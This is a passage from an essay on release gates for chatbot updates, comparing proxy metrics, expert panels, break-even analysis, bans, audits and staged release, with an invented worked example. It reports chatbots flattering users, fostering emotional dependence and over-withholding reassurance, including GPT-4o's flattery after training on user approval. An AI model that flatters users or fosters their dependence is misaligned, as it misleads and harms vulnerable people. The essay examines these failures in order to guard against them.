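| GPT-5 update, October 2025 | Emotional reliance improved from 0.507 to 0.976 | Already in use |
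| GPT-5.1, November 2025 | Emotional reliance slightly worse than in October | Released while OpenAI investigated |
| GPT-Live-1 (voice), July 2026 | Emotional reliance 0.91, against 0.72 for the older voice mode | Released |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Self-harm worse, from 0.967 to 0.901; emotional reliance from 0.989 to 0.961 | Released |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Emotional reliance among under-18s better than for GPT-5.6 Sol | Released |

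The August release came close to the situation OpenAI had described in its promise. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of unacceptable messages tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%, a change that OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) calls statistically significant. OpenAI released the model anyway because online tests with real users had shown no increase in bad answers, and it gave those tests more weight than the simulated proxy.

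OpenAI had a reasonable argument for this. It builds the simulations around cases that its models find hard, so a drop there may barely show up in ordinary conversations. But with self-harm the hard cases matter most, and online tests are poor at finding rare failures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) warned that such measurements have wide error bars. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show signs of strong attachment to the chatbot in a given week. At that rate, a test with 100,000 users in each group would include about 150 such people per group, and could reliably detect only an increase of about a third or more.

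None of the cards in the table specifies a score that would have stopped the release. The cards for GPT-5.1 and the August models also include no sycophancy score, though OpenAI may still test for it internally. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that the company had not disclosed its release benchmarks or arranged for anyone independent to verify its fixes.

Some evidence suggests that people at OpenAI can delay a launch. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, Zico Kolter testified that the board's safety and security committee, which he chairs, had formally requested delays twice. It is unclear from the quoted testimony whether a measurement or a judgement prompted the requests.

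### Proxies

A proxy is most useful for showing whether things are getting better or worse. OpenAI used three measures to assess its October 2025 improvement in how its model handled emotional reliance. Failures on its test fell by 95%, and its estimate of bad answers in real traffic fell by about 80%. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older baseline than the other two measures used, found 42% fewer undesirable answers. All three measures suggest an improvement, but the size of the improvement varies widely between them.

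Part of the gap probably comes from how OpenAI made the test. If a company collects conversations because its current model handles them badly, that model will score badly on them. Another model of the same overall quality would make different mistakes, so it would score better on this set. A gate that compares two versions should therefore include cases chosen without using either version's outputs.

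A proxy is dangerous when the harm itself improves the score. Daily return visits are a reasonable sign that people find a spelling checker useful, but if a chatbot fosters dependence, its return visits rise as the harm gets worse. OpenAI added users' thumbs-up ratings to GPT-4o's training rewards, which probably favoured agreeable answers, and then judged the result by users' approval, which had the same bias.

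Proxies can also measure one error but not its opposite. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models on 390 conversations that invited sycophancy and 110 in which the user deserved reassurance. When the researchers instructed the models to put accuracy first, Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, but it wrongly withheld reassurance in 41.8% of the other conversations, up from 5.5%. GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy fell from 27.4% to 3.1%, while its rate of withheld reassurance rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. A gate with only a 10% limit on sycophancy would pass both models under that instruction, despite the increase in withheld reassurance.

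The remedy is to limit both errors, as China's standard does for refusals. But those limits apply to what the model writes and don't measure whether a person comes to rely on it emotionally. Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, makes this complaint about OpenAI's tests of mental health and emotional reliance, which check only whether an answer violated the company's policy. A lonely user could end up talking only to the model even if every message it wrote followed that policy.

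### Structured expert judgement

Experts can notice problems that nobody has written a test for, as OpenAI's testers did. But an uneasy feeling is easy to dismiss at a launch meeting. A company can give it more weight by naming the reviewers beforehand, requiring them to write down their reasons, recording any dissent, and making clear to everyone who has to prove what.

Without a good metric, the decision often depends on who has the burden of proof. In January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, advised NASA against launching *Challenger* in cold weather. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that he had no data to quantify his concern and could say only that conditions were "away from goodness". He felt that the engineers had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to show it was safe. Managers overruled them, and seven people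 died. OpenAI's testers were in a similar position, though with far less at stake. If the company had required their approval before a launch, their doubts would have been enough to delay it.

NASA now has a formal procedure for dissent. The two sides write up their disagreement together and take it to the next level of management. This doesn't guarantee a better decision, but a senior manager has to make the decision knowing about the disagreement, and investigators can later find out who made it.

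The main objection to using an expert panel is that experts disagree. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether answers to users in distress were desirable, they agreed with each other 71–77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. If each answer was either right or wrong, and clinicians made mistakes independently, agreement of about 75% would mean that each clinician was right about 85% of the time. A majority of five would then be right about 97% of the time. In practice, clinicians with similar training make similar mistakes, so adding members improves a panel's accuracy less than this calculation suggests, and it helps more if the members have different backgrounds.

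Experts can also seem more reliable in hindsight than they are. OpenAI's testers were right about GPT-4o, but nobody outside the company knows how many harmless updates had also felt slightly off to them. A tester who objects to every update will eventually be right. If reviewers record a prediction before each launch, such as "users will complain about flattery within a week", the company can learn after twenty launches whose doubts justify delaying a release.

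### Break-even analysis

When American regulators can't measure a rule's benefit, they can work out how large it would have to be to justify the cost, then judge whether it is plausibly that large. The White House budget office recommended this "threshold" or "break-even" analysis to federal agencies in its 2003 guidance, Circular A-4.

The Justice Department used break-even analysis in 2010 for rules on wheelchair access to public toilets. The rule for one type of toilet room would cost about $32.6 million a year more than the benefits the department could price. The other benefits, that disabled people would avoid humiliation and gain independence, had no market price. The department expected disabled people to use the improved rooms about 677 million times a year, so the rule would break even if these benefits were worth just under five cents a visit to them, and few people would deny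 that avoiding humiliation is worth that much. For another type of room, the figure was about $2.20.

A release decision can work the same way. Suppose a company would lose $10 million by delaying an update to a chatbot with 100 million users, and values preventing one case of serious harm at $50,000. The delay is worth the cost if it prevents more than 200 cases ($10 million / $50,000), or 2 per million users. The company only has to know whether the delay is likely to prevent more or fewer than 200 cases, not the exact number.

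Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews regulations, defended the method in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014). He argued that it shows officials what information they lack. They can often decide using a lower or upper bound, or by comparison with a harm that agencies have already valued. When they can't, they can still offer a "conditional justification", which states the assumption the decision depends on so that others can dispute it.

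Critics reply that the valuation smuggles in the answer:

| Value of preventing one case | Cases the delay must prevent | Per million users |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 2,000 | 20 |
| $50,000 | 200 | 2 |
| $500,000 | 20 | 0.2 |

A manager can choose the first row to justify launching or the last to justify waiting, and can also change what counts as a case, from a hospital stay to a month of feeling lonelier. Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor, objected in 2012 when the Justice Department put a price on rape to analyse rules against it in prisons. Break-even analysis is unsuitable for such wrongs and for violations of other rights that nobody should price.

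A company can also manipulate the estimated cost of a delay, understating it by counting only its own losses or overstating it by exaggerating the benefits of the new version to users. A delay deprives users of the new version's improvements. If those are worth 50 cents to each of the 100 million users, the full cost is $60 million, and the delay must prevent 1,200 cases at $50,000 each to justify it.

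The method works best when every reasonable valuation gives the same answer. If experts thought a repair would prevent at least 5,000 cases, the delay would be worth $10 million on every row of the table. If they thought it would prevent 50 to 500, the decision would depend on the valuation, and the company should admit that it is making a moral choice.

### Bans that need no metric

A regulator or company can avoid the measurement problem by prohibiting a use altogether. The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or at school, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies even if a system's error rate is low, and nobody has to estimate the harm to employees' dignity.

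Bans suit uses that are wrong in themselves, or that have small benefits and could do serious damage. They work poorly for a general chatbot that does a great deal of good and a little harm, because a ban would remove both. A company can still ban particular behaviour. For example, OpenAI trains its models not to engage in romantic roleplay with users it believes are under 18.

The main objection to a ban is that people will argue about what it covers instead of how to measure the harm. According to the European Commission's guidelines, a call centre may not use software to track its employees' anger but may use it to track its customers' anger, even though the software and the phone call could be the same. Some arbitrariness of this kind is tolerable because a clear rule is easier to enforce than a vague one, even if it draws the line in a slightly odd place.

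Someone still has to check that the banned behaviour doesn't happen. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that Astra did better than its predecessor in all six of the company's tests for users under 18. A month later Common Sense Media, a child safety group, tested ChatGPT for Teens and found it failed in five key areas. The group called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

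A company can also drop its own bans, which are much easier to reverse than bans in law. OpenAI prohibited developers from using its models for adult content in 2021, after staff worried about users who had fallen in love with chatbots on the app Replika. In October 2025, when ChatGPT's safer default model was proving less popular, Altman announced plans to allow erotic conversations for adults.

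### Duties to assess and audit

The EU's Digital Services Act sets no pass mark for the systemic risks that the largest platforms and search engines must assess. As Hacker and colleagues summarise them, these risks concern illegal content, fundamental rights, civic debate and elections, and the well-being of minors and the public. A company must assess these risks every year and before it launches a feature likely to critically affect them. It must then reduce the risks it finds and pay for an independent audit.

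The duty to assess risks before a launch has stopped one product. In April 2024 TikTok launched a version of its app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The European Commission opened proceedings because TikTok had not first assessed the risks, especially addiction among children, and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself within days, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU. The Commission only had to show that TikTok had not done the assessment, so it could act without measuring how addictive the rewards were.

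The audits have achieved less. Companies published the first reports in late 2024. Under the audit rules, a single negative finding makes the overall opinion negative, and several services received negative opinions. These put some failures on the public record but didn't take any of the services off the market. Auditors relied heavily on benchmarks the companies supplied, and some gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges and poor transparency, not for the systemic risks that are hardest to measure.

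Auditors can check whether a company held a meeting, wrote a report and followed its own procedure, but they find it much harder to judge whether its measures made public debate healthier. Hacker and colleagues cite critics who complain that the Act has no core definition of systemic risk. They also cite research on a "convergence problem", in which lawyers, engineers and social scientists can describe the same risk in legitimate but incompatible ways. An auditor who has to choose between those descriptions will tend to choose the one supported by documents.

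These duties are therefore better at catching a company that ignored a risk than one that assessed it badly. They are still useful, because such a rule would have required OpenAI to assess sycophancy before releasing the GPT-4o update, though the company could have concluded that the risk was low.

### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a few users first and expands access only if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use the model to produce fake news. It published four versions of increasing size between February and November, and released the largest after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

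A staged release is a gate only if the developer states in advance what would make it stop or withdraw the model. Otherwise each stage adds pressure to continue, because more people are using the model and the launch announcement is closer. The conditions can be qualitative. For example, a company could commit to pausing if two of its five reviewers see the same new problem in the first week's conversations.

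This method works for harm that is quick, visible and reversible. GPT-4o's flattery was obvious within two days. If OpenAI had spent a week on the opt-in "alpha" phase it later proposed, a few thousand volunteers would probably have noticed the flattery before the update reached hundreds of millions of people.

A staged release would miss harm that develops more slowly. If dependence takes six months to develop and each stage lasts two weeks, the model will reach everyone before the first users become dependent. Some harm also continues after the developer withdraws the model. For example, a newspaper that has gone out of business doesn't reopen, and people keep their copies of published weights.

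Emotional reliance is a difficult case because the harm itself makes withdrawing the model painful. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025, some users told the company they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers within days. The more dependent users become on a chatbot, the more of them will protest its withdrawal, so any condition for withdrawing it needs to take effect early.

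### Writing down what nobody can measure

In its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises organisations to document the risks that they will not or cannot measure, and to consider ways of tracking risks for which no metric exists yet. It also warns that being unable to measure a risk doesn't imply that the risk is either high or low.

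This advice is modest, but it would have been useful in April 2025. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but it was not on the list of things expert testers were to look for. If the launch document had included the line "sycophancy: no test; some testers uneasy", the person who approved the update would have had to read it and sign below it.

*RAIRC04-BP02 Consider trade-offs between release criteria*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, adds that developers should record conflicts between criteria and the reasons for each threshold. A developer that accepts a slightly colder chatbot to reduce flattery could then explain the choice a year later.

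A list of unmeasured risks can become boilerplate that a company attaches to every release without changing anything. To prevent this, each entry needs a named person responsible for it, a review date, and a description of the evidence that would change the decision. An entry that has stayed the same for five releases is a sign that nobody is working on the problem.

### Arbitrary judgement and false precision

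Most of these methods face two opposing objections. One is that judgement is arbitrary and commercial pressure easily overrules it. The other is that people who demand a number where no good one exists will get a bad one and trust it too much.

Much in OpenAI's history supports the first objection. In April 2025, the company gave usage figures more weight than its testers' judgement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and that an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. With that goal in place, a reviewer who thinks an update is too clingy is arguing against a company target.

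Numerical results have been overridden too. In August 2026, the company went ahead with a release despite a statistically significant decline in a safety test, because it preferred another measurement. The figures that outweighed the testers' judgment in 2025 measured how much people liked and used the product, so they were themselves a form of commercial pressure. A score or a panel's verdict can withstand that pressure only if it is binding.

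False precision is the more serious problem for break-even analysis and for proxies. A result of "2 cases per million" looks like a finding, even though it depends on a $50,000 figure that someone chose. The best defence is to show the whole range and check whether the decision changes within it. Refusing to use numbers at all would be worse, because a decision to launch already implies that the harm is less bad than the delay, and without a calculation nobody can see by how much.

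The methods fail in different ways, so a gate can use one to catch problems that another misses. A review panel can block a release that scores well on proxy metrics, and those metrics can show a gradual decline that the panel has grown used to.

### A worked gate for emotional reliance

The company and results in this example are invented. The company wants to release an update to its general chatbot, which has 100 million users, but worries that the new version will make lonely people slightly more dependent. Before testing, it writes the following rules.

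| Part of the gate | Rule | First build | Second build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned behaviour | No romantic roleplay with under-18s and no pleading with users who want to leave, in 300 attempts at each | Pass | Pass |
| Encouraging reliance, in 2,000 simulated long conversations | Plausible increase of less than 1.5 percentage points | Up 0.2, plausibly 1.2: pass | Up 0.1, plausibly 1.1: pass |
| Withholding deserved warmth, in 2,000 others | Plausible increase of less than 1.5 percentage points | Down 0.2, plausibly up 0.7: pass | No change, plausibly up 0.9: pass |
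| Five named reviewers | At least four are satisfied | Two: block | Four: pass |
| First million users, for four weeks | Plausible increase in signs of strong attachment of less than 10% | Not reached | Up 1%, plausibly 7%: continue |

The "plausible" increase is the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. The company compares each build with a version it froze at the start of the year, to catch small increases that add up.

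The reviewers are two clinicians, a researcher who studies loneliness, a former heavy user of chatbots and a member of the company's tone team. Each uses the build for a week, reads the same 100 conversations and writes an opinion. The company has to satisfy the reviewers, who don't have to prove harm. Three of them reject the first build because it ends nearly every conversation with a personal question, which makes the conversation hard to leave. Neither proxy measures these questions, so without the reviewers the company would have released the build.

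The head of product objects that a four-week delay will cost $10 million, including the loss to users. The company uses break-even analysis to test this objection. If 0.15% of its users show signs of strong attachment, that is 150,000 people. If preventing a case of serious harm is worth $50,000, the delay is worthwhile if removing the habit spares 200 of them such harm, or one in 750. At $5,000 a case, it would have to spare one in 75. The reviewers find one in 750 easy to believe and one in 75 possible. The company can't use the calculation to overrule them, but if the break-even rate had been one in two, it would have had good reason to ask whether its gate was too strict for the next update.

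Engineers remove the habit and rerun everything. Four reviewers accept the second build. The fifth, the former heavy user, writes that the build remembers too much about people's private lives and predicts that users will start to treat it as a confidant. A board committee has to answer her dissent in writing before the launch. The committee lets the release proceed but adds a withdrawal condition based on her prediction. The company will switch the memory feature off if reviewers see the pattern she described in the first month's conversations.

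The company then gives the update to a million randomly chosen users and compares them with a million who keep the frozen version. The measured increase has to be below about 4% for the largest plausible increase to stay below 10%. An update that changed nothing would meet this condition about 86% of the time, so the company accepts roughly a one in seven chance of stopping a harmless update.

Four weeks is too short to catch slow harm, so the company asks 40,000 volunteers to take part for a year. It randomly assigns half to the frozen version and half to whatever version is current. Every three months, the volunteers answer questions about loneliness, dependence and time with friends. A comparison of this size can detect an average difference of about 0.03 standard deviations, if the most dependent people don't drop out. If dependence is more than 0.05 standard deviations higher in the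 group using the current version, the company must undo the changes most likely to have caused it. The company will probably release several updates during the year, so the comparison will measure their combined effect.

The launch record lists what none of this measures: teenagers who lie about their age, effects that take longer than a year, and friends and partners who never use the chatbot but see less of someone who does. One named employee is responsible for each entry and has to report on it before the next release.
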